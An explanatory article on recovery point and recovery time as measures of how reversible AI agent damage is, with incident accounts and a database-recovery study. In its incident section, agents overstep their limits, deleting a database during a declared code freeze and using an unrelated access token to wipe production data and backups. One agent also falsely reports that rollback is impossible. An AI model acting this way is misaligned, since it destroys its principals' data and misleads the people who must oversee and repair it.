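# Recovery Point and Recovery Time as Measures of How Reversible AI Agent Damage Is

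## What recovery point and recovery time mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing databases. Companies let agents work on the systems that hold their orders, customer records and program code, and an agent with permission to change such a system can also damage it. Disaster recovery is the practice of restoring computer systems and data after fires, hardware failures, attacks and human mistakes. Planners describe a recovery by how much recent data is lost and how long the recovery takes. Neither measure depends on what caused the damage, so both also apply to damage by agents.

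Recovery point and recovery time concern how much was recovered after damage and how soon, which is more useful to ask than whether the damage was reversed. Suppose an agent deletes a table from a company's database and staff restore it from a backup. The table exists again, but the backup was probably some hours old, so anything customers and employees entered in those hours is missing, and nobody could use the table during the repair. Calling the deletion reversed would ignore these losses, but saying it was not reversed seems worse, since that would group it with a deletion that left no copy anywhere.

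The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) describes the status of a recovery as a gradient rather than a binary state. It is referring to a recovery still under way, with some systems back before others. The same is true of a finished recovery, because a restore, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, can succeed and still leave something missing.

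*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment that attacked the stored state an agent keeps about itself and then restored it. In one set of trials, every successful restore also removed a legitimate update that the test procedure had inserted. The design fixed that loss at one update, so these trials don't show how much a restore usually loses. To estimate that, the paper measured ordinary sessions without attacks. The median session changed one stored object, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 objects depending on the kind of work. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and stored state and found that only 27 offered any way to roll that state back.

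### Backups, snapshots and change logs

A backup is a copy of files or programs for recovering them later if necessary. A snapshot is a read-only image of data at one moment, and a storage system can often make one quickly and in little space by saving only the parts that change afterwards. A change log records every change to a database in order. In point-in-time recovery, staff restore an old copy, and the database software then repeats the logged changes up to a moment the staff choose.

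PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, from the database system's manual, explains how to restore data to an earlier moment. PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a "write ahead log", mainly so that it can return to a consistent state after a crash. An administrator who keeps a full copy of the files and all the log files written since can replay the log and stop at any point, such as just before an accidental deletion. The method restores all the databases in an installation together and cannot restore a single table. Going back an hour to recover one table therefore also undoes the last hour's changes to every other table, unless staff restore to a separate machine and copy the one table across.

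### The three targets

The usual reference for these terms is *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), which NIST wrote for US government agencies and which practitioners call SP 800-34. Planners who follow it begin with a business impact analysis to find out which parts of an organisation's work depend on a system and what happens to that work when the system stops. They derive three figures from this analysis.

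The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest interruption of a business process that the system's owner will accept, taking all its effects into account. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time that a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources, business processes and the MTD becomes unacceptable. The MTD therefore applies to a process, such as paying suppliers, while the RTO applies to equipment or software that the process depends on.

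The RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because work remains after the system is running again. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity*, an extract from a handbook by the consultant Susan Snedaker, gives the formula MTD = RTO + work recovery time. Work recovery time is the time staff need to re-enter lost data and clear the backlog from the outage. With an MTD of three days and an RTO of one day, they have two days for this. Snedaker remarks that planners from IT departments tend to overlook work recovery time, since they see the job as finished when the machines are back up.

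Swanson and colleagues define the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation recovers its data, given the most recent backup. They do not count the RPO as part of the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), but the two are related, because the more data a restore loses, the longer staff will need to re-enter it.

In common usage the RPO is a duration. SNIA's *Recovery Point Objective*, a dictionary entry by a storage industry association, defines it as the longest acceptable period before a failure from which changes may be lost. This period can be zero. VITA's *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from the glossary of Virginia's state IT agency, gives both a point in time and a tolerable period as senses of the term. NIST's guide starts with the point in time but uses a duration in its sample analysis of paying a supplier's invoice, which has an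 MTD of 72 hours, an RTO of 48 hours and an RPO of "12 hours (last backup)".

An RPO can be stated as a duration or as a point in time, and it is easy to convert between them. If a disruption comes at 15:00, an RPO of 12 hours means the restored data must be current to at least 03:00. A duration is more practical for a plan because nobody knows beforehand when the disruption will come.

### Targets and results

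Organisations choose all three figures themselves. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes both the RTO and the RPO as "defined by the organization", and Swanson and colleagues explain how an organisation might settle on one. Longer outages cost more, but so does the equipment needed for faster recovery. The two costs balance at a point somewhere between a cheap tape backup and an expensive duplicate system, and that point differs from one organisation to the next.

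An RPO of 24 hours means the owner was prepared to lose up to 24 hours of data. The loss from a given restore depends on whether the backups ran and how long before the damage the last one finished, so nobody can tell from the RPO alone how much it will be.

The literature does not always distinguish the recovery point a system is required to meet from the one it achieves. The main text of the NIST guide defines the RPO as the point to which data "can be recovered", which sounds like a capability, while the sample template and the glossary define it as the point to which data "must be recovered", which is a requirement. AWS's *Elastic Disaster Recovery Concepts*, documentation for a service that continuously copies servers to the cloud, gives the service's RPO as typically under a second and explains how to measure it. The service measures how far the copy lags behind the original, which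 is a result.

The actual recovery point is how long before the damage the restored data end, and the actual recovery time is how long after the disruption the service works again. Staff can measure both in a real incident or in a recovery drill, a test in which they cause damage on purpose and time their recovery from it. These actual figures, rather than the objectives, show how reversible the damage was.

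Some tools and publications already compare actual recovery points and times with their targets. Commvault, a maker of backup software, offers a report in which an administrator enters an RPO and an RTO and sees each computer's "Actual Recovery Point" and "Actual Recovery Time" beside them. The software uses the times of backup and restore jobs to determine whether a computer met its targets, so these figures probably leave out the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. TechTarget's *RPO vs RTO* has an illustrative table in which an important application has a planned RPO of half an hour and an actual one of an hour and a half. Bartock and colleagues suggest that organisations count the recoveries that achieved their objectives, and they recommend exercises and tests partly to find out whether the targets were realistic.

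In an invented example, an online shop backs up its database every night at 02:00 and has set an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of 4 hours. One day at 15:00, an AI agent deletes the orders table, and the shop can no longer take orders. Staff notice at 15:30, restore the 02:00 backup, and have the shop open again at 21:30.

The restored table stops 13 hours before the deletion, so the actual recovery point is 13 hours and the shop met its RPO of 24 hours. The actual recovery time is 6.5 hours, so the shop missed its RTO of 4 hours. The 6.5 hours include half an hour of detection delay, the time between the damage and someone noticing it. A planner could arguably leave out this delay and start the clock at 15:30, because the glossary of the NIST guide defines the RTO by the time that a system spends "in the recovery phase". The shop would still have missed its target, with 6 hours. But the longer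 figure is the right one for judging how much harm the agent did, because customers could not order from 15:00 on.

The 13-hour loss was largely a matter of luck. With the same 24-hour RPO, the shop would have lost half an hour of orders if the agent had deleted the table at 02:30, just after the backup, and 23.5 hours if it had done so at 01:30. If the previous night's backup had failed without anyone noticing, the shop would have lost 37 hours of orders in a deletion at 15:00, well beyond the target.

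### Reversibility as a pair of numbers

We can then write the outcome of a recovery as the pair (lost work, downtime). Lost work is every legitimate change missing after recovery, whether made before or after the damage. For the shop, the pair is (13 hours, 6.5 hours). Its lost work equals its actual recovery point because no orders could come in once the table was gone. If the agent had scrambled the delivery addresses instead, the shop would have kept taking orders until someone noticed at 15:30. Restoring the 02:00 backup would then have removed 13.5 hours of orders, including those taken after the damage.

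Hours only approximate the amount of work lost. Thirteen hours starting at 2 a.m. contain fewer orders than thirteen hours starting at 9 a.m., so a shop that can count the missing orders should do so. Recovery point and recovery time also describe only the system that staff restored. If the agent had sent cancellation notices, restoring the system would not have removed them from customers' inboxes.

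A pair of (0, 0) means full reversal, with no data lost and no downtime. At the other extreme, no copy survives and everything the table ever held is lost. Even then, downtime can be short. The shop's staff could create an empty orders table in ten minutes and start selling again, but every past order would still be gone. A quick return to service is therefore weak evidence that anyone reversed the damage. Most cases fall between these extremes.

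One outcome is better than another if it is at least as good on both numbers and strictly better on one, so (2 hours, 3 hours) beats (13 hours, 6.5 hours). Some pairs can't be ranked this way. Suppose the shop had also kept a change log, and the part of it in safe storage ran to 14:00. Replaying the log on top of the nightly backup would have cut the data loss to one hour, but suppose the replay was slow and the shop reopened only at 03:00 the next morning. That outcome, (1 hour, 12 hours), is better than (13 hours, 6.5 hours) on data but worse on time, so the two numbers alone don't determine which deletion was more reversible.

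Putting a price on each kind of hour can settle it. In *Designing for disasters*, Keeton, Santos and colleagues (2004) built a tool that automatically chooses storage and backup equipment. Instead of a fixed RPO and RTO, the user gives it two penalty rates, the cost of an hour of lost updates and the cost of an hour of outage. They tried it with rates typical of particular kinds of organisation. With those rates, the total cost of an outcome is the loss rate times the lost hours plus the outage rate times the hours of downtime. The shop's two outcomes compare as follows.

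| Kind of system | Cost per hour of lost data | Cost per hour of outage | Nightly backup only (13 h, 6.5 h) | Backup plus change log (1 h, 12 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student accounts | $500 | $500 | $9,750 | $6,500 |
| Company documents | $500,000 | $500 | $6,503,250 | $506,000 |
| Online retailer's web server | $500 | $500,000 | $3,256,500 | $6,000,500 |

For the company documents, the slow recovery with little data loss costs about one-thirteenth as much as the fast one. For the retailer's web server, it costs nearly twice as much, because an outage stops sales, whereas the retailer can replace lost data from other sources. The fast recovery becomes cheaper once an hour of outage costs more than about 2.2 times as much as an hour of lost data.

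Keeton and colleagues concede that such rates are not easy to determine, but they think it is simpler than choosing the right RTO and RPO directly. Another weakness of a constant rate is that it assigns the same cost to the twentieth hour of an outage as to the first. An MTD instead assumes that an interruption past some length does a kind of harm the organisation cannot accept. If the shop's MTD were 10 hours, the 12-hour recovery would be unacceptable whatever it cost.

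## What AI agents have destroyed and how much came back

People whose AI agents have destroyed data sometimes publish what happened, and a few of these accounts have enough detail to roughly estimate the lost work and the downtime. Founders usually know when their service stopped and came back, so the actual recovery time is often easy to work out. They are less precise about the actual recovery point. After getting years of records back, they tend to write that everything returned and seldom say whether that includes the last few hours.

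### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the program they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the app's database. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and live data, so the agent's experiments could affect real records.

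The agent told Lemkin that no rollback was possible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and the data was recovered, but according to SaaStr the false answer nearly prevented that. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and offered a "one-click restore for your entire project state".

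SaaStr gives neither a recovery time nor a recovery point, but the documentation quoted by The Stack gives a hint about the recovery point. A rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards every later change, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database. If Lemkin's data came back this way, the restore probably removed any changes made between the last checkpoint and the deletion. The loss may have been small, since few legitimate changes should happen during a freeze, and the unauthorised code changes the agent made during it do not count as lost work.

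It is also unclear how much the downtime mattered. SaaStr describes the records as live business data, whereas The Stack suggested that "production" overstated the status of a pet project Lemkin was building to test Replit. The deletion itself is not in dispute. Fortune (2025) relied on Lemkin's social media posts, but Masad acknowledged the incident and called it unacceptable.

Replit has since separated test databases from live ones. Its documentation page *Data recovery* describes checkpoint rollback for test databases and point-in-time restore for live ones, with seven days of history on the Core plan. If an agent deleted a live database again, a point-in-time restore should therefore lose less work than a checkpoint rollback.

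### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a file listing what it manages. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* traces the loss of the database to that file, which was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to duplicate existing equipment.

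Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list. Grigorev saw the command beforehand and let it run because he thought the list held only duplicates. It removed the whole course platform, including a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

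In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that he was not worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 02:00. But the deletion had removed the backups along with the database, and his account showed none. He began planning how to rebuild the records for the course then in progress. The records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

According to Grigorev's timeline, the deletion happened at about 23:00 on 26 February. He upgraded to a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his bill, and at about 00:30 AWS confirmed that it still had a snapshot he could not see. The platform was back at about 22:00 on 27 February, for an actual recovery time of about 23 hours, although he also writes that AWS restored the snapshot exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

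Grigorev found out within an hour and a half that a copy existed, and spent almost all the remaining time waiting for AWS to make the snapshot available. He has since set up a nightly job that builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. If he had kept his own copy, he could probably have reopened within a few hours.

The recovery point is harder to establish. Grigorev writes that AWS "restored everything", and he found 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers. But he gives no count from before the deletion, so this number doesn't establish whether any rows were missing. If AWS restored the backup from 02:00 that day, the restored data stopped about 21 hours before the deletion. Students were working through the final modules of a course, so some had probably submitted homework in those hours. Neither the post nor the interview mentions missing submissions.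 AWS may have had a newer copy, or Grigorev may have thought a day's homework too minor to mention compared with 2.5 years of it.

### PocketOS

Jeremy Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held both the live database and its backups. In a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. He contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, so the detection delay was short.

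The newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old. Staff restored it, and customers could use the software again, but all reservations and new accounts from those three months were missing. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more.

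On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Both sides confirmed that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, ABC News). The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's account, but Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the restore as "apparently in full".

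The measured loss therefore changed during the incident, although the deletion did not. On Saturday the actual recovery point was three months, and after Sunday it was apparently close to zero, because the people doing the restore could by then use other copies. An assessor writing on Saturday would have called most of three months' records irreversibly lost. By Monday the same assessor might have described a long disruption with almost no data loss.

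The PocketOS incident also shows why recovery time needs a definition. The software was completely down for less than 30 hours, but it lacked complete data for roughly two days. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident tracker, has an AI-generated summary that lists a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". The 30 hours is the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and the software was already running on old data by then.

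Restoring the old backup first was probably the right decision. If PocketOS had waited for Railway, its customers would have had no software for those two days, and on Saturday nobody knew whether Railway could recover anything. But the early restore created a new problem, because customers were then entering bookings in the old database while Railway held the newer one. Abdelwahab does not mention how PocketOS combined the two. Any booking dropped in the process is also lost work.

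Of these incidents, this one comes closest to downtime without data loss. But the rental firms were without their records on Saturday morning, and the recovery on Sunday came too late to help them.

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request but did not get the same result. The customer asked on Railway's support forum, in *Postgres volume lost*, for any copy the company might have, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The customer's post does not mention an agent. If Railway kept disaster backups for everyone at the time, as Abdelwahab writes, a copy of that volume may have existed too.

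A later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, tried to use PocketOS as a precedent in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer had run a command that deletes a section of a database and everything in it. Replies said that this was a different scenario without the same safeguards, and that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped, because the command empties a database but leaves the volume in place.

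Railway has since introduced such a delay for requests like the agent's. Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but they had no such window if a program requested the deletion directly. The 48-hour window now applies to both. A repeat of the PocketOS deletion should therefore lose very little data if someone notices within two days.

### Claude Opus 5 and a professor's notes

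In late July 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, had wiped the live database of a personal web project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news article about the post, reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems without approval. The damage came within about ten minutes.

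The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with a program's code. Madden (2026), writing for the company that makes Prisma, explains what happened in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. To plan a change, older versions of the tool could use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties without warning at the start of every run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from outdated instructions.

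The wipe affected all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, user accounts, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the outdated instructions did not include them. The agent itself reported the damage within minutes, which kept the detection delay short. In the Replit case, by contrast, the agent's false report about rollback could have prevented any attempt at recovery.

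Backups and other sources restored most of the contents but not all, and the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov gives no recovery point or recovery time. The only source for the case is one Reddit user's account, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists the systems involved as "alleged". Madden's explanation makes the story plausible, since the maker of Prisma confirms that the tool behaves this way, but it does not confirm the incident. Madden was also promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database.

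A case from November 2026 ended better, according to the one article cited here. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, a file storage service whose version history Claude could not reach. Version history keeps earlier copies of each file as it changes, so the recovery point was probably recent, though Cross does not give one.

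### The measured losses

The table sets out the five incidents.

| Incident | What the agent deleted | First usable recovery point | Final recovery point | Time without service | Who held the copy | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | About 2,400 records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Replit | Customer and provider |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of course data, and the servers | None until AWS found a snapshot | Unknown, perhaps 21 hours | 23 to 24 hours | AWS | Founder only |
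| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and its backups | About three months | Near zero, exact figure unknown | Under about 30 hours, but roughly two days without complete data | Unknown for the old backup, Railway for the final copy | Founder and provider |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables | Unknown | Unknown, recovery only partial | Unknown | Developer's backups and other sources | One Reddit user |
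| Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and a year of notes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Dropbox | One news article |

None of these accounts gives an exact final recovery point. At best, they indicate how much work was lost with a range or a phrase such as "all their data", and such a phrase can hide a day of missing entries.

In four of the five incidents, an outside company held the copy used to recover the data. Grigorev and Crane each lost their database and their own backups in a single command and did not know that the outside copies existed, so neither could have predicted the recovery from what their accounts showed. An estimate based on their backup schedules before the deletion would have been too optimistic, and one made an hour after it would have been too pessimistic.

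### Why the incidents give no rate

The table covers only five incidents, and none of the accounts gives a denominator for calculating a recovery rate, such as the number of agent sessions with permission to delete a database. The table therefore can't show whether data usually comes back.

The incidents also became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Lemkin was posting about his experiment as it happened, Grigorev writes a newsletter, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Most people who lose data have no such audience. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo wrote that he had asked Railway's built-in agent about a connection error, and that it had deleted the database and the disk with the data. The disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. The thread has no replies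 and is marked "Solved", so it is unclear whether he got anything back.

This selection could distort the picture in either direction. A deletion that staff repair from a backup in ten minutes is less interesting to report, so public cases probably overstate the typical loss. But a company that permanently loses its customers' records may prefer to keep quiet, so those cases may be missing too.

Publicity may change the outcome. Crane got his data back half an hour after he reached Railway's chief executive, while the customer who had asked on the forum eleven days earlier was told the deletion was permanent. Two cases are too few to show whether the attention made the difference. Cooper has said that Railway takes all customers' data seriously, and the company may have learned between the two cases what it could recover. Still, an organisation planning for an agent's mistakes should not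 assume it would get the help Crane got.

The people giving these accounts also have their own interests. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway had customers to reassure, so their agreement that the data came back is stronger evidence than either company's word alone. Grigorev's account of the DataTalks.Club incident is the only one, but it is easier to believe because he blames himself rather than AWS or Anthropic.

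Incident trackers do not solve these problems, because they depend on the same reports. The OECD entry on PocketOS repeats the losses from Crane's first post. The AI Incident Database has three reports on the Opus 5 case, but all three probably go back to the same Reddit user.

Headlines are even less useful, since they tend to give the size and speed of a deletion, and neither is a good guide to how much comes back. PocketOS lost its entire database in nine seconds and apparently recovered nearly all of it, while the developer of a small personal project with 22 tables recovered only part of the data. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Cross dates that incident to September 2026 and adds that the agent had instructions to change only a test copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's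 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the size of the loss in its title.

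## Whether a copy survives the agent's mistake

After losing their own backups, Grigorev and Crane depended on copies held by outside companies. Recovery point and recovery time both assume that some copy is left to restore from. A copy is left only if someone made one, the agent's permissions did not let it destroy that copy, and any undo window is still open when someone notices the damage.

The actual recovery point is the newest copy that meets all three conditions. If none does, everything is lost, even if the backup schedule looked good.

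### Copies that nobody made

Many database engines, the programs that store and retrieve data, keep nothing by default that would reverse a deletion. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares what several engines keep, based on their documentation. PostgreSQL can archive its change log, but only after an administrator turns archiving on. MySQL keeps a change log by default, while the closely related MariaDB does not. MySQL's log can restore lost data without a separate backup only if it goes back to when the database was empty.

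Valkey, a database that holds its data in memory, regularly saves a snapshot to disk. When Kaya and colleagues ran the command that empties every database on a Valkey server, the server immediately replaced the snapshot with an empty one, so it could not be used to restore the data.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. The show could not air, so presumably nobody had a usable copy of the edit.

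### Copies within the agent's reach

Backups work well against disk failures because the disks holding the live data and the backup rarely fail together. The probability of losing both is the probability of losing the live data multiplied by the probability of losing the backup given that the live data is gone. If each disk had a hypothetical 2% chance of failing in a year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500.

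Now suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of deleting the database in a year, and that one credential gives it access to both the database and the backups. If a single command deletes both, the copies no longer fail independently. The probability of losing the backup when the database is lost rises from 2% to 100%, and the chance of losing everything in a year is one in 50, even though the company has as many copies as before.

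Replicas, the copies that some databases continuously update on other machines, do not help either. AxonOps' *Cassandra Backup and Restore Overview*, vendor documentation for the Cassandra database, gives the example of someone who means to delete inactive users from a test system but is connected to the live one. The deletion spreads to every replica, and by the time anyone discovers the error, the rows are gone from all of them.

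PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, and a token the company had created could delete that volume. *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a gu-log blog post that retells Crane's account, says the company created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know it could also delete storage volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, the broadest of Railway's four levels, although tokens limited to a single project were available. The gu-log post also quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy Crane could still get at was three months old, so that became his recovery point.

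Suppose the online shop in the earlier example keeps its nightly backups in the same cloud account as its database, and also sends a copy to another company at 02:00 on the first of each month. If an agent deletes the orders table at 15:00 on the 20th, the recovery point is 13 hours. If the agent also deletes the nightly backups, the recovery point is 19 days and 13 hours, even though every nightly backup until then had met the shop's RPO of 24 hours.

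Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes. In the support forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, an employee wrote that the company was also separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both. The employee recommended an off-site copy for anything important. Another reply pointed out that a storage bucket inside a Railway project is deleted along with the project, although customers have 48 hours to recover it.

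Restoring a backup can also destroy other copies. Railway warns that a restore removes any newer backups, so an employee or agent who restores one that is too old may lose a better, newer one.

### Undo windows

Some services hide deleted data and erase it later, and until then the customer can restore it with a command or a click. The undo windows below come from the suppliers' own pages: ClickHouse, which makes a database for analysing large amounts of data, Snowflake, PingCAP's *UNDROP TABLE*, Apache Cassandra's settings reference, and Abdelwahab for Railway.

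| Service | What a customer can undo | Default undo window |
|---|---|---|
| ClickHouse, on the customer's own servers | A dropped table | 8 minutes |
| ClickHouse Cloud, shared databases | A dropped table | 8 hours |
| Snowflake | A dropped table, schema or database | 24 hours, longer for a fee |
| TiDB Cloud Lake (PingCAP) | A dropped table | 24 hours |
| Railway | A deleted volume or project | 48 hours |
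| Cassandra | A dropped or emptied table | No limit unless the operator sets one |

Dropping a table deletes both its data and its structure. An undo window helps only if it is longer than the detection delay plus the time staff need to find and run the undo command. The shop's staff noticed the missing table after half an hour, which would have been too late for ClickHouse's eight-minute window but early enough for every other window listed here.

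When agents work unattended, damage is likely to go unnoticed for longer. If an agent drops a table at 23:00 and staff find out at 08:00, the eight-hour window has already closed. If an agent deletes data at 18:00 on a Friday and staff find out at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed, too long to recover the data even on Railway. The agent's report may not shorten the delay, since at least a fifth of the damaging trials in Kaya and colleagues' study ended without a usable account of the damage.

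An agent can also close or block the undo window. In ClickHouse, adding SYNC to the drop command gives up the undo. In TiDB Cloud Lake, the undo command returns an error if a table with the same name already exists. An agent that notices its mistake and creates an empty replacement table would therefore block the recovery, at least until someone renames or removes the replacement. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. He gives no figures, but this seems plausible.

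Ordinary backups also expire, so they have a kind of undo window too. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If a customer uses all three and someone notices the damage within about five days, a daily backup from at most a day before the damage still exists. After that the customer may have to use a weekly backup, which can be up to seven days older than the damage, and later a monthly one. After 89 days no scheduled backup from before the damage is left.

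### Scripted mistakes with and without a backup

Kaya and colleagues, who develop the open-source database tool LibreDB Studio, published a study in November 2026 that tests whether data can be recovered after the kind of mistake an agent makes. They know of no earlier study that compares database engines in this way.

In one part of the study, which uses no AI model, the researchers wrote 22 typical mistakes as database commands, based partly on real incidents. The mistakes include dropped tables, deletions of far too many rows, mass updates, a table structure change that fails midway, and a clean-up of test data run on live data. A script ran the mistakes on four relational database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite), skipping any that did not apply to a given engine.

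The researchers had marked every fiftieth live record as protected. After each mistake, the script ran a recovery drill with the engine's own tools and counted the loss as permanent if any protected records were still missing or altered.

The script ran the mistakes once with no preparation for recovery and once with the minimum backup that the vendor's documentation describes. That backup was a full copy plus archived change logs for PostgreSQL, an export of the databases plus the change log for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file for SQLite.

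| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

A few mistakes did no permanent harm even without a backup, but these were not really recoveries. Two of them changed only access rights. In the others, the script deleted data inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when the user confirms it, and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite can cancel the dropping of a table in this way, but MySQL and MariaDB confirm it immediately, so they have one more permanent loss. Once a destructive change to the protected records was confirmed, none of the four engines could undo it without preparation.

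MySQL's result is probably worse than it would be on a real server. The researchers loaded the test data with MySQL's change log switched off and cleared the log before each run, so the log could not rebuild anything. A server whose log covers its whole history might recover more.

With the backup, the drill recovered every protected record on all four engines, and waiting ten minutes before starting it made no difference. The restore left one kind of damage on MySQL and MariaDB. Any administrator account the mistake had created was still there, because the export covered the shop's databases but not the server's user accounts. Staff who restore one of these engines after an agent incident should also check its user accounts.

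The zeros in the last column show that the vendors' recipes work, and Kaya and colleagues present them as a check of the recipes. The script made each backup right after loading the data, and no one changed the data between the backup and the mistake, so there was no newer work to lose. The test therefore shows whether data returns, but not how much recent data a restore would lose. The scripted commands also left the backup files alone, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

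### Live agents on nine engines

In the other part of the study, AI agents worked on a fictional online shop. Each agent could run database commands, list the objects in the database and write a final report, but could not access the server's files. Most tasks were ordinary requests with a hidden danger, such as cleaning up the test system or freeing space on a disk that was 95% full, and a few were harmless ones included for comparison.

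Kaya and colleagues ran their main experiments on four models small enough to run on a laptop, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They tested no frontier model or commercial agent, so the study can't show how often a stronger agent would make these mistakes. Its findings about recovery should apply better to stronger agents, because what a database keeps after a table is dropped does not depend on which model dropped it.

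Each engine went through 432 trials with the access rights from its quick-start instructions and no backup beyond what it keeps by default. The table shows how many trials lost protected records before and after the recovery drill. The last column leaves out trials that lost only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with loss after recovery | Trials that permanently lost original records |
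|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 of 431 | 17 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Before recovery, ClickHouse had the most trials with loss and Cassandra had the fourth most. After recovery, these two had the fewest. The other seven engines have no undo of their own in this setup, so their numbers stayed the same. Small differences between those seven mean little, because each engine's 432 trials come from only 36 differently worded tasks, and repeated runs of the same task nearly always ended the same way. For MySQL's loss rate of 15%, an interval that allows for this repetition runs from about 7% to 25%.

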